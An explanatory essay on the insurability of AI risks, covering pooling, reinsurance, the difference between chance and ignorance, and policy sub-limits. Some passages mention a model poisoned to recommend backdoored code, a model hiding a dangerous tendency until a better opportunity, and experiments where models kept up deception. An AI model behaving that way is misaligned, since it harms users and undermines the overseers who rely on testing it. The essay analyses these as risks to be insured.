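# Can AI catastrophes be insured? Chance, ignorance and the limits of risk transfer

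## How insurance and hedging work, and the two kinds of uncertainty

Insurance is a contract in which one party pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the other promises to cover certain losses if they happen. Firms buy it against fire, theft, injured customers and faulty products, and many could not do business without it. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now want the same protection against losses from AI. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, reports a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in the world's six largest insurance markets. More than 90% saw a need for cover against losses from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request), and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it.

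To meet that demand, insurers would have to cover harm done by systems whose behaviour even their makers cannot predict. A fire insurer can estimate the odds of a fire from records of house fires going back generations. Nobody has a comparable record of failures for advanced AI models, and developers do not understand the models well enough to work out the odds without one.

### Pooling

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each worth $300,000 and each with a 1 in 500 chance of burning down in any year. The expected loss per house is $600 a year ($300,000 divided by 500), although in any given year nearly all owners lose nothing and a few lose the house. The insurer can expect 20 fires a year. If the fires are independent, meaning that one fire makes another no more likely, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) is about 4.5 fires, and most years will have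 between 11 and 29 fires.

The stability comes from the size of the pool. If the loss on one policy has a standard deviation of σ, the average loss over n independent policies has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For one house, σ is about $13,400. The standard deviation of the average loss falls to $1,340 over 100 houses, $134 over 10,000 and $13 over a million. By the law of large numbers, the average loss gets closer to the expected $600 as the pool grows. Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, described this as an apparent paradox, because an insurer has to build stability out of the uncertainties it takes over from other people.

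Pooling fails if the losses share a cause. If the same 10,000 houses were in one dry valley, where the danger was a wildfire that would burn all of them or none, each house would still have a 1 in 500 chance of burning and an expected loss of $600. The insurer would still collect about $6 million a year to pay for fires, but the wildfire would cost it $3 billion. Insurers call such losses correlated, and they call the build-up of exposure to them accumulation. Pooling also depends on the figure of 1 in 500 being right. If the true chance is 1 in 50, the insurer has underpriced every policy by a factor of ten, and selling more of them increases the total it can expect to lose.

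### Premiums, limits and reinsurance

An insurer has to charge more than the expected loss, and everything above the expected loss is called the loading. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) divides a suitable premium into the expected loss, an allowance for expenses, and safety loadings for process risk and parameter risk. Process risk is the ordinary fluctuation of losses from year to year, and parameter risk is the chance that the insurer has misestimated the expected loss.

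The fire example shows why the two safety loadings behave differently. An insurer that wants a margin of three standard deviations against bad years needs about $400 per policy with 10,000 houses but only about $40 with a million, so a larger pool makes cover cheaper. A larger pool does not reduce the loading for parameter risk, because a mistaken estimate is wrong for every house. Only better evidence can reduce that error.

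Insurers also cap their payouts. A policy limit is the most the insurer will pay under a policy, and a sub-limit caps one kind of loss within it. These limits can fall well short of the losses a buyer fears. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, OpenAI has reportedly secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while its rival Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

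Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. The economists Cutler and Zeckhauser explain that it lets an insurer pass on part of a concentrated risk, and that it moves risks that are large for a whole society to those best able to bear them. The insurer with policies in the dry valley might pass half of them to a reinsurer that also covers shipping in Asia and hail in Kansas. Sharing a risk among more carriers reduces the uncertainty each one bears but never eliminates it, and Berliner, who worked for the Swiss Reinsurance Company, pointed out that the sharing can go only so far. The world has a limited number of firms willing to carry risk, and each further transfer costs money, so at some point the cost exceeds the benefit.

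### What buyers know and do

An insurer's risk also depends on its customers, who may change their behaviour once they have cover (moral hazard). For example, a company with full cover against AI errors has less reason to pay someone to check the output. Customers also know things about themselves that the insurer does not.

Adverse selection arises when buyers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Suppose half of the houses have sound wiring and a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, and half have bad wiring and a 3 in 1,000 chance. The average is still 1 in 500, so an insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone $600 plus loading. Owners with sound wiring have an expected loss of only $300, and many decide the cover is not worth buying. As they leave, the average expected loss on the remaining houses rises towards $900, the insurer raises its price, and more owners with sound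 wiring drop their cover.

Insurers have standard answers to both problems. Carrier Management (2016), a trade magazine, listed those used in cyber insurance: audits before the sale, questionnaires, certificates that a firm's systems comply with a standard, limits, and deductibles. Limits and deductibles leave the buyer with part of the loss, and so with a reason to take care. The survey by Jia and colleagues suggests that insurers of AI will need such tools. Firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already suffered serious failures with it, showed more interest in cover than others. This is only a hint of adverse selection, which arises from differences in risk that the insurer cannot see. Heavy users have more to lose, and an insurer that can see how heavily a firm relies on AI can charge it more.

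### Hedges, futures and event contracts

A hedge is a financial position that gains value if a feared event happens. The classic example is a futures contract, an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a fixed later date. For example, a bakery might agree in March to buy 100 tonnes of wheat in September at $250 a tonne. If wheat costs $300 a tonne by then, the bakery gains $5,000 on the contract, which offsets the higher cost of its flour. If wheat costs $200, the bakery loses $5,000 on the contract but saves about as much on flour.

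An event contract pays a fixed sum, often $1, if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. A price of 12 cents for a $1 contract implies that traders as a group put the chance at roughly 12%, though fees and the extra that some traders will pay for protection can affect the price.

An insurer pays for a loss that the policyholder has suffered and can prove. A future or an event contract pays its holder according to a price or an event, whether or not the holder has lost anything. This saves the cost and delay of examining claims, but it creates basis risk, the chance that the payout does not match the loss. A hospital that held contracts on "a major AI outage" might collect after an outage that did not affect it, and get nothing after a smaller failure that ruined it. Some insurers are experimenting with policies that fall between the two, which Jia and colleagues describe.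 These policies have a parametric trigger, meaning that they pay a preset amount if a specified AI failure occurs.

Insurance and hedging also draw their money from different sources. An insurer uses premiums from many customers to pay the few who suffer losses. The bakery's gain comes from the counterparty to its contract, perhaps a farmer worried about low prices. A hedge therefore doesn't need a large pool of similar risks, but it does need someone willing to take the opposite position. Few businesses gain when an AI system does damage in the way that a farmer gains from high wheat prices, so a hedge against AI harm would have to rely mostly on investors who want payment for bearing the risk.

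### Chance and ignorance

The insurers' split between process risk and parameter risk is an instance of a more general distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) comes from chance and remains even when the odds are known. For example, nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the die is loaded, and more information can reduce it. Throwing the die a thousand times would show fairly well whether it was loaded, but if the die was fair, the throws would not help predict the next one.

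Berliner made much the same division, tracing uncertainty to either indeterminacy or ignorance, but he doubted that anyone can draw the line between them once and for all. A Turing machine, an idealised computer, can generate a sequence of signs that no simpler machine can distinguish from a random one. One observer may therefore see chance where a better-equipped one sees ignorance. For an insurer, the practical question is whether somebody could find out more, and at what cost.

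The American economist Frank Knight made a different distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where we can measure the probability and "uncertainty" for cases where we cannot. Later writers speak of Knightian uncertainty when no probability is defensible, and of ambiguity when the probability is known only vaguely, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50.

The two pairs of terms overlap, but aleatory and epistemic describe where the uncertainty comes from, while Knight's terms describe whether anyone can put a number on it. A motor insurer does not know whether a new customer drives carelessly. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from ignorance. If the insurer's records show that one in ten such customers drives carelessly, it has a usable probability and faces what Knight calls risk. Uncertainty can also come from chance and still have no known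 probability, as when someone draws from a well-shaken urn with no idea what it contains.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg made urns of this kind the standard illustration. The reinsurer Gen Re uses a version with two urns of 20 marbles each. One urn is clear and holds one amber marble and 19 blue, so a bet on amber has a 1 in 20 chance of winning and a fair price. The other is frosted and could hold any mixture of amber and blue, so the probability of drawing amber could be anything from 0 to 1.

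Ellsberg was concerned with how people choose. In his version, the known urn held equal numbers of red and black balls, and he observed that many people would rather bet on that urn whichever colour wins the prize. No single estimate of the unknown urn's contents can justify this. Someone who prefers the known urn when red wins must think the unknown urn is less than half red, and if they still prefer the known urn when black wins, they must also think the unknown urn is less than half black. Both can't be true, because the two shares have to add up to one. The natural reading is that people dislike not knowing the odds, in itself, and will give something up to avoid it.

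The claim that the frosted urn has no price is open to dispute. Berliner commended the maximum-entropy principle, a rule from information theory under which the best estimate is the one that assumes the least about missing information. If all we know is that there are two colours, the rule gives each a probability of one half. An insurer could use that probability to set a price, at ten times the rate for the clear urn, but it would have no evidence that the price was right.

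Gen Re illustrates this for AI with an invented portfolio of 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit and an average premium of $15,000. In an ordinary year, about 200 policyholders suffer a contained incident costing $250,000 on average. The insurer knows this from its own records, so it can expect $50 million in claims against $150 million in premiums. Gen Re then supposes that 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and that an attacker has poisoned the underlying model so that it recommends code with a hidden backdoor. No insurer has recorded such an event. Gen Re concludes that its probability is "not estimable" and that the insurer can state only a maximum loss of $8 billion, which is 4,000 policies at $2 million each. A sub-limit of $100,000 for losses of this type would lower the maximum to $400 million, whatever the probability. "Not estimable" may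 be a little strong, and "ambiguity" is perhaps the fairer word, because attackers have tampered with ordinary software suppliers before and underwriters can reason from those cases.

### Insuring or finding out

A person who faces a possible loss can act on what is already known or try to learn more first. Hirshleifer and Riley's economics survey *The Analytics of Uncertainty and Information* (1979) builds its account on this contrast. Their later book of the same name calls the first kind of action "terminal" and the second "informational". Buying insurance or a hedge is a terminal action, because the buyer takes current knowledge as fixed and makes the best of it.

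A homeowner who suspects her wiring is faulty can buy a fire policy, which will pay for the house if it burns but doesn't change the chance of a fire. Or she can have an electrician inspect the wiring, and then decide whether to rewire, insure, do both or do neither. The inspection is worth paying for only if some possible finding would change her decision, and it won't help her predict a lightning strike. Learning reduces only epistemic uncertainty, while a policy pays out whichever kind of uncertainty was behind the fire, provided an insurer was willing to sell it. In practice, inspection and insurance often go together, since the insurer may want the wiring inspected before it quotes a price.

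### Berliner's criteria of insurability

Insurers judge whether they can cover a new kind of risk by nine criteria that Berliner set out in *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists only eight because it omits legal restrictions, which Biener and colleagues, Jia and colleagues and CSIS all include. Jia and colleagues applied all nine to generative AI.

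| Criterion | What it requires | Generative AI, as assessed by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses strike by chance, independently, at odds the insurer can estimate | Hard to judge where nobody has systematically validated the system |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst single event would not ruin the insurer | Fails |
| Average loss | The typical claim is moderate | Fails |
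| Loss frequency | Losses happen often enough to give data and fill a pool | Little data yet; enough losses likely in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The buyer does not know or control far more than the insurer can check | Fails |
| Premium | The price covers the insurer's costs and buyers can afford it | Extra loading may price out smaller firms |
| Cover limits | The most the policy pays is enough to be worth buying | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
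| Public policy | The cover fits society's values and does not encourage crime | Harmful or biased content may offend social norms |
| Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still moving |

A "fail" means that the risk violates the criterion under traditional insurance models. CSIS counts three fails in the study, five criteria that are under strain, and one that poses little difficulty. Jia and colleagues call their assessment subjective and open to debate. It covers only the losses of commercial enterprises, such as those from copyright claims and faulty medical advice, and not disasters on a national scale.

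The verdict on average loss is the easiest to question. CSIS supports it with the spread of known cases, which runs from 812 Canadian dollars for a false statement by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. But these are very different kinds of claim, and a wide spread does not by itself rule out insurance. Biener and colleagues examined 994 cyber losses that ranged from $100,000 to $13 billion, with a median of $1.9 million and a mean of $40.5 million, and still found average loss no obstacle to cyber insurance. The real difficulty is probably that insurers of AI have far fewer cases to work with.

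The case is stronger on maximum loss. Biener and colleagues thought the worst cyber losses were manageable, partly because insurers cap each policy, and in their data only 16.8% of incidents were linked to a loss at another firm. Capping each policy protects an insurer less when one faulty model can cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. The insurer can lower the caps, but a policy that pays very little then fails its buyers on cover limits. Many insurers have gone further and begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

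Information asymmetry, the remaining criterion that generative AI fails, concerns cases where the buyer knows something the insurer does not. A hospital knows more than its insurer about how its doctors use a model, but the hospital, the insurer and the developer may all not know how the model will respond to a new kind of request. If nobody knows, the riskiest buyers have no private information that would make them keener to buy insurance, and the insurer cannot learn the answer from a questionnaire. This shared ignorance belongs under randomness in Berliner's scheme, because the insurer cannot estimate the odds. Jia and colleagues call that criterion challenging to satisfy because the skills and tools to validate AI systems are lacking, but they do not count it among the three that generative AI fails.

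## Which AI risks are matters of chance and which of ignorance

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a new AI system will cause a disaster in its first month of use at 5%. To find the chance over five years, she might treat each month as an independent roll of a 20-sided die. The chance of getting through all 60 months without a disaster is then 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the chance of a disaster is about 95%. The same calculation gives 95% for 60 copies of the system running at once for a month.

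She may instead have meant that the system is almost certainly safe, but that there is a 5% chance it is so dangerous that it will cause a disaster on its first day. If it causes no disaster that day, it is safe, so the risk is 5% for the first month and still 5% for the whole five years. The risk is also the same for 60 copies as for one.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of disaster every month. The risk for the first month is again 5%, but over five years it is about 50%, because a dangerous system would almost certainly have caused a disaster by then. Each month without a disaster is some evidence that the system is safe. After a year without one, the probability that the system is dangerous falls from 50% to 22%, and the risk for the following month falls from 5% to 2.2%. This inference needs care with advanced AI, because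 a system waiting for a better opportunity to do harm would also get through its first year without a disaster.

A risk compounds over repeated trials when the trials are independent, so risk from chance usually compounds and risk from ignorance usually doesn't. But training an AI system might settle its values for good, like a single throw of a die. The danger would then come from chance but would not grow with each month of use. Risk from ignorance can also compound. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of all possible questions, always the same ones, and nobody knows which. A user who asks 100 unrelated questions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

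A bare percentage therefore leaves out how much evidence it rests on, which an insurer needs to know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes replacing it with three numbers that add up to 100%: an expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. One expert might answer 25%, 75% and zero, and another 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Both fit a probability of 25%, because in each case a quarter of the evidence points to a catastrophe, but the second expert has hardly any evidence either way.

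### What pooling can and cannot remove

For an insurer, policies take the place of months. Let X be the loss on one policy, and let θ (theta) stand for something that the insurer doesn't know and that affects all its policies, such as the failure rate of a model that every policyholder uses. Assume that the losses would be independent if the insurer knew θ. A standard result, the law of total variance, then gives the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average loss over n policies:

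Var(average loss) = E[Var(X|θ)]/n + Var(E[X|θ])

Here E means an average and the bar means "given". The part due to chance, E[Var(X|θ)], is the ordinary scatter of losses at a given failure rate, averaged over the rates the insurer thinks possible. Dividing it by n reflects the same pooling effect that made the house fires predictable. The part due to ignorance, Var(E[X|θ]), measures how much the expected loss varies across those possible rates. It isn't divided by n, so selling more policies doesn't reduce it.

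An insurer might sell 10,000 policies, each of which can produce at most one claim a year. If it knows that the chance of a claim is 1%, it expects 100 claims with a standard deviation of about 10. If it instead thinks that the chance is 0.1% with probability 0.9 and 9.1% with probability 0.1, it still expects 100 claims, because the average rate is still 1% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1%). But the variance of the rate is now 0.9 × (0.001 − 0.01)² + 0.1 × (0.091 − 0.01)², or 0.000729. This gives a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, which is 270 claims over 10,000 policies.

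| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation if the insurer knows the rate | Standard deviation if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 270 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 27,000 |

As the pool grows, the standard deviation of claims falls from 100% to 1% of the expected number if the rate is known, but stays at about 270% if the rate is unknown. The expected figure of 100 claims is also misleading, because the insurer will almost always get either about 10 claims or about 910. A premium based on 100 claims would bring in ten times what the insurer needs in the first case and about a ninth of it in the second.

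But one year of claims would end this ignorance. At the low rate, the number of claims would average 10 and rarely exceed 20, while at the high rate it would rarely fall below 820. Even a trial run of 100 policies would probably be enough, since a year without any claims has a 90% chance at the low rate and only about a 1 in 14,000 chance at the high one.

Actuaries use a standard rule from credibility theory to decide how far to trust such a record. They give n policy-years of experience a weight of n/(n + k) and the earlier estimate the rest, where k is E[Var(X|θ)] divided by Var(E[X|θ]). In this example k is about 13, so 13 policy-years of claims count for about as much as the earlier estimate. An insurer that can survive one bad year can learn the rate and change its price.

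The formula also shows that some ignorance is harmless to an insurer. Suppose that each customer has its own failure rate, 0.1% for nine in ten and 9.1% for the rest, but the insurer can't tell which customer is which. It knows just as little about any single customer as before, but the standard deviation over 10,000 policies is back to 10, because the pool will contain the two kinds in roughly those proportions unless adverse selection changes the mix. Motor insurers have this kind of ignorance about their drivers. Pooling fails only if the insurer's ignorance concerns something that many policies share.

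### A single catastrophe

With one policy instead of 10,000, the two versions of the example can't be told apart. When the insurer doesn't know the rate, the chance part of the variance is about 0.0092 and the ignorance part about 0.0007. Their sum is 0.0099, the same as the variance of a claim with a known chance of 1%. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) makes the same point about a coin that may not be fair. Separating chance from ignorance may make no difference to someone who cares about only one toss.

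An AI catastrophe that could happen only once is like that single toss. For such an event, the difference between chance and ignorance matters mainly because of what people could learn beforehand, and they learn slowly from experience. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is either 0.1% or 9.1%, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 as before. One year without a catastrophe lowers the probability of the higher rate from 10% to 9.2%. Ten such years lower it to about 4%, and it takes about 25 to reach 1%. The insurer of 10,000 policies learned far more in one year because it observed 10,000 trials, while the world as a whole has only one trial a year. A catastrophe would raise the probability of the higher rate to 91%, but by then the loss would already have happened.

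Developers can create more trials by testing a model before release, which works well for common failures but badly for very rare ones. In a paper by Jonathan Uesato and others on estimating small probabilities of catastrophic failure, random testing would need millions or billions of runs to find a single failure, according to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. Even three million runs without a failure would support only 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, and only if the tests resemble real use. Uesato and his colleagues proposed an adversarial approach instead, which searches for failures deliberately.

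### Where the line falls

The examples so far have taken the division between chance and ignorance as given. Berliner doubted that anyone could draw it permanently, and structural engineers, who estimate how likely a bridge or dam is to fail, have reached a similar view in practice. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) count an uncertainty as epistemic only if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by collecting more data or refining the model. They defend the division as useful because it shows which uncertainties somebody could reduce.

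*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) treats the highest future water level at a levee as a matter of chance and the levee's capacity to withstand it as a matter of ignorance. Floods vary from year to year however much anyone knows about them, while the levee has a particular strength that engineers could measure better. Similarly, the requests that reach an AI model in use vary from day to day, while the model has a fixed but poorly understood tendency to fail on some of them.

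*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a structure that fails if the load exceeds its strength. The strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of failure is 0.27%. But an engineer has to estimate those averages from limited data. If the true average strength is 45, the probability of failure is 1.0%, almost four times as high. More data would make the estimates of the averages more precise, but the load would still vary. Li and colleagues point out that describing chance also depends on knowledge, because engineers use past records of wind to work out how it varies.

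Different modellers may draw the line between chance and ignorance in different places, as the example of the Turing machine showed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether uncertainty counts as epistemic, or due to ignorance, depends on which experiments are available. *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* says that a simpler model of earthquakes has more chance variation and less scientific uncertainty than a more detailed one, because whatever the model leaves out looks like random scatter.

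If an insurer recorded only whether each customer used a chatbot, AI claims would appear to be scattered at random among its customers. If it also recorded which model each chatbot ran on, it might find that most of the claims came from one model, and it could then investigate why.

Some machine-learning researchers think the two labels do more harm than this. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, find that popular definitions of the two kinds directly contradict each other. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers want to measure. An insurer probably doesn't need to resolve these disagreements, as long as it can tell whether the same unknown affects many policies.

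### Why shared ignorance makes joint failures likelier

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's most important warning is that ignorance can make otherwise independent events dependent, and that an analyst who mistakes ignorance for chance may overlook this dependence.

The figures from the insurance example show how large the effect can be. Suppose a hospital relies on two automatic checks to catch a model's dangerous advice, and each check misses 1% of cases. If the hospital knows that rate and the misses are independent, both checks miss the same case 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose both checks share an unknown rate, which is again either 0.1% (with 90% probability) or 9.1% (with 10% probability). The chance that both miss is then 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091², or about 1 in 1,200, eight times higher. A third check widens the gap, with all three missing one case in a million at the known rate and about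 one in 13,000 at the shared unknown rate.

*Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* distinguishes "objective" dependence, where failures actually tend to occur together, from "state-of-knowledge" dependence, where the estimates of the failure rates are linked. Two chatbots that run in the same data centre are objectively dependent because one power cut stops both. If an insurer estimated the error rates of two chatbots from the same flawed test, both estimates would be wrong, even if the chatbots had nothing else in common. An insurer can look for objective dependence in a list of its customers' suppliers, but the list won't show whether its estimates share a mistake.

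### Errors of a fixed model in routine use

Among AI harms, the everyday errors of a model that stays the same and does the same job come closest to chance. Suppose a retailer's chatbot answers 100,000 similar questions a month, and staff find that 20 of the answers are seriously wrong. The error rate is about 0.02%, with a standard error of about 0.0045 percentage points, and a few more months of data would make the estimate more precise. The victims and their losses are also fairly easy to identify. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) puts financial losses from chatbot errors in the class of risks that private insurers have historically handled best, and notes that major insurers are already trying out policies for them.

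The retailer still doesn't know the exact rate. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, we know the odds for certain only in idealised textbook cases, such as fair dice and coins. But the remaining doubt is small enough for an insurer to cover with a modest loading on the premium, as long as the model and the questions stay the same.

The questions may change. Customers might start asking the retailer's chatbot about medicines, or learn to phrase requests to get around its rules. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that lists new applications and new ways of prompting among the behaviours that nobody can fully anticipate before a model goes into use. A rate measured on last year's questions can therefore go out of date even if the model does not change.

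### New versions of a model

An update changes the model itself, so the new version may fail more or less often than the insurer's record of the old version shows, or on different questions. In the 10,000-policy example, an insurer that has learned that the rate is 0.1% expects 10 claims next year, with a standard deviation of about 3. If an update redraws the rate from the same two possibilities, n in the credibility rule returns to zero and the insurer again expects 100 claims, with a standard deviation of 270.

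That is the extreme case. A new version often resembles the one before it, and the old record then deserves some weight. But insurers can't tell from old claims how much weight to give it, because the claims contain no information about what the developer changed. Better average performance isn't enough to go on either, since a version that makes half as many errors overall could still make a new kind of error that costs far more.

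When a developer updates a model that thousands of firms use over the internet, the firms tend to move to the new failure rate at about the same time, so pooling their risks can't remove the insurer's ignorance of that rate. Also, if the developer releases three versions during the term of an annual policy, the insurer has priced that policy on evidence about a model that may be gone within months.

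### Harmful tendencies nobody has found

A model might have a dangerous tendency that its developer has not discovered, such as deceiving its users in some unusual situation. This resembles the version of the 5% example in which the uncertainty comes from ignorance. Either all copies of the model have the tendency or none do, so observing more copies adds little information until one of them meets the situation that triggers it.

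Research can turn some of this ignorance into something more like chance. Lohn cites evidence that models, once deceptive, kept up the deception 85% of the time, and an analysis in which models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Others could check these measured rates by repeating the experiments. But experts still don't know when a model would begin to deceive in real use, how real crises would develop, or how far people would follow a model's advice. Lohn concludes that uncertainty about the existential risks of AI will stay mainly epistemic for some time. That seems right for disasters without precedent, but it does not apply to everyday harms, which leave records.

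Carpenter and colleagues argue that for the most advanced AI models, even the list of possible harms is incomplete, and an analyst can't attach a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. Regulators assessing a new drug, by contrast, may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it costs. The variance formula doesn't help with unforeseen harms, because the insurer must first write down the possible values of θ. The contrast with medicine is partly a matter of time, since by Carpenter and colleagues' own account, medicine needed over a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make side effects countable.

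### Deliberate misuse

Misuse involves people who choose when and how to act, but if enough of them act separately, their choices can look like chance to an insurer. Lohn notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, so methods designed for chance often work, even though the attackers' motives and new techniques remain partly unknown. An insurer could treat routine fraud with AI-written messages in the same way.

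Those statistics hold only while criminals keep using roughly the same methods. An attacker who finds a new way past a model's safeguards can reuse it and share it with others, and every firm that relies on the model becomes vulnerable at once. The poisoned coding assistant in Gen Re's hypothetical portfolio is an example. The safeguards may have had the weakness since release, in which case the firms shared a hidden fault even while their claims looked unrelated.

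There are almost no statistics on rare and extreme misuse. In a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams played malicious groups planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have arrived at a deadlier weapon, or found other ways of using such models to cause mass harm. Developers have also since replaced the models tested with much more capable ones, so the result may not apply to current models, just as an insurer's claims record may not apply after an update.

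### Unsettled law

A liability insurer also has to predict what courts will make its customers pay for. Tran imagines that a firm in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's free model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The firm's liability may be relatively clear, but whether the American company would also have to pay is unsettled and may differ between countries.

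No amount of testing would resolve this uncertainty, because it concerns the law rather than the model. If a supreme court held developers liable for what other firms build on their models, every insurer of those developers would face larger claims at once, possibly including claims for harm done before the ruling. Legislators can also change the law, but they sometimes abandon their proposals. The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive to take account of the difficulty of proving harm from AI, but its proposed AI Liability Directive never became law. An insurer that raised its prices in expectation of the second directive would have charged for a duty its customers never had.

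## The view that a harm with unknown odds cannot be priced

An insurer that can't estimate the chance of a loss can still decide how much it is prepared to lose. In August 2026 Gen Re argued that insurers should handle the largest AI and cyber risks this way. A premium rate is an average over possible losses, so setting one requires some idea of how often each loss occurs. Insurers don't know how often a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which many firms build their own systems) will fail, because no such failure has yet happened on a large scale. A pricing model will still produce a figure, but that figure will rest on an untested assumption.

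Gen Re concludes that insurers must control such losses through policy wording. Before setting a rate, the insurer decides whether to cover the extreme loss in full, cap it or exclude it.

### A cap that needs no probability

Gen Re's hypothetical portfolio of 10,000 cyber policies brings in $150 million in annual premiums, of which $100 million remains after ordinary claims and before expenses. An attack through a coding assistant that 4,000 of the policyholders share could cost the insurer up to $8 billion, or 53 years of premiums. A sub-limit of $100,000 per policy reduces that maximum to $400 million, about 267% of one year's premiums. The insurer can calculate the reduced maximum without knowing how likely an attack is, by multiplying the number of policyholders that use the assistant by the sub-limit.

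Gen Re chose the size of the sub-limit with reinsurance in mind. Most cyber reinsurance is quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and losses. Many of these contracts cap the reinsurer's payments at around 300% of the premium it receives, and few go above 400%. Suppose the insurer passes on half of its business, and the reinsurer receives $75 million and will pay up to $225 million. With the sub-limit, a year of ordinary losses plus the coding-assistant attack would cost $450 million, and the reinsurer's half would be exactly $225 million. Without the sub-limit, the reinsurer's half would be about $4 billion, but it would still pay only $225 million, and the insurer would have to pay the remaining $7.8 billion.

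To calculate the 267%, the insurer has to know which suppliers its customers share. Gen Re recommends counting the policyholders that depend on each provider and using the largest count. The count may miss some providers, since a firm doesn't always know which AI model is inside the software it buys. Even without a list of providers, the insurer could lose at most $1 billion in a single event, about 667% of premiums, because it has only 10,000 policies. Two events in one year could cost twice as much, unless the policies also cap the total for the year.

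The policy also has to define which losses the sub-limit applies to. The industry's model wording for cyber insurance defines an event as widespread if a single trigger affects at least five outside computer systems, although each insurer can choose its own number. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, requires stand-alone cyber policies to exclude, rather than cap, losses from state-backed cyber-attacks and to include a robust basis for attributing an attack to a state. Attribution may be hard in practice, so an insurer that has capped its losses on paper could still end up in court over which losses fall under the cap.

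Even with a cap, an insurer still needs a probability to judge whether its premiums are high enough, but a very rough one will do. Without the sub-limit, an insurer with $100 million a year to spend on the shared attack breaks even only if the attack happens no more than once in 80 years. With the sub-limit, it can afford an attack every four years. Nobody can say with confidence whether to expect an event that has never happened every 50 years or every 500, but an underwriter might be more willing to bet that it will happen less often than every four years.

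| | No sub-limit | Sub-limit of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's maximum loss from the shared attack | $8 billion | $400 million |
| Maximum loss as a share of annual premiums | 5,333% | 267% |
| Frequency of attack at which the insurer breaks even, before expenses | Once in 80 years | Once in 4 years |
| Loss left with policyholders if each of the 4,000 loses $2 million | None | $7.6 billion |

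The policyholders keep the loss that the insurer avoids. In the worst case, each of the 4,000 firms would receive $100,000 towards a $2 million loss and would have to cover the other $1.9 million itself. These firms know no more than the insurer about the odds of an attack. Because the loss is spread over 4,000 firms, none of them owes billions, and the larger ones might cope. But firms buy insurance mainly for losses they couldn't cope with, and in the worst case this policy would leave a small firm with such a loss.

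### How far insurers have gone in excluding AI

Many insurers carry AI risk that they never decided to take on, because their older policies neither expressly include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover, while a policy that expressly includes AI provides affirmative cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. An insurer that accepts Gen Re's argument should find silent cover alarming, since it has no price or cap designed for AI, and the quickest remedy is to exclude AI.

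Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from policies using three optional standard forms from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts policy wording that much of the industry uses. Verisk is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The insurers AIG and Chubb can now use the existing forms, but this is weak evidence that they intend to, since AIG told the Journal that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically.

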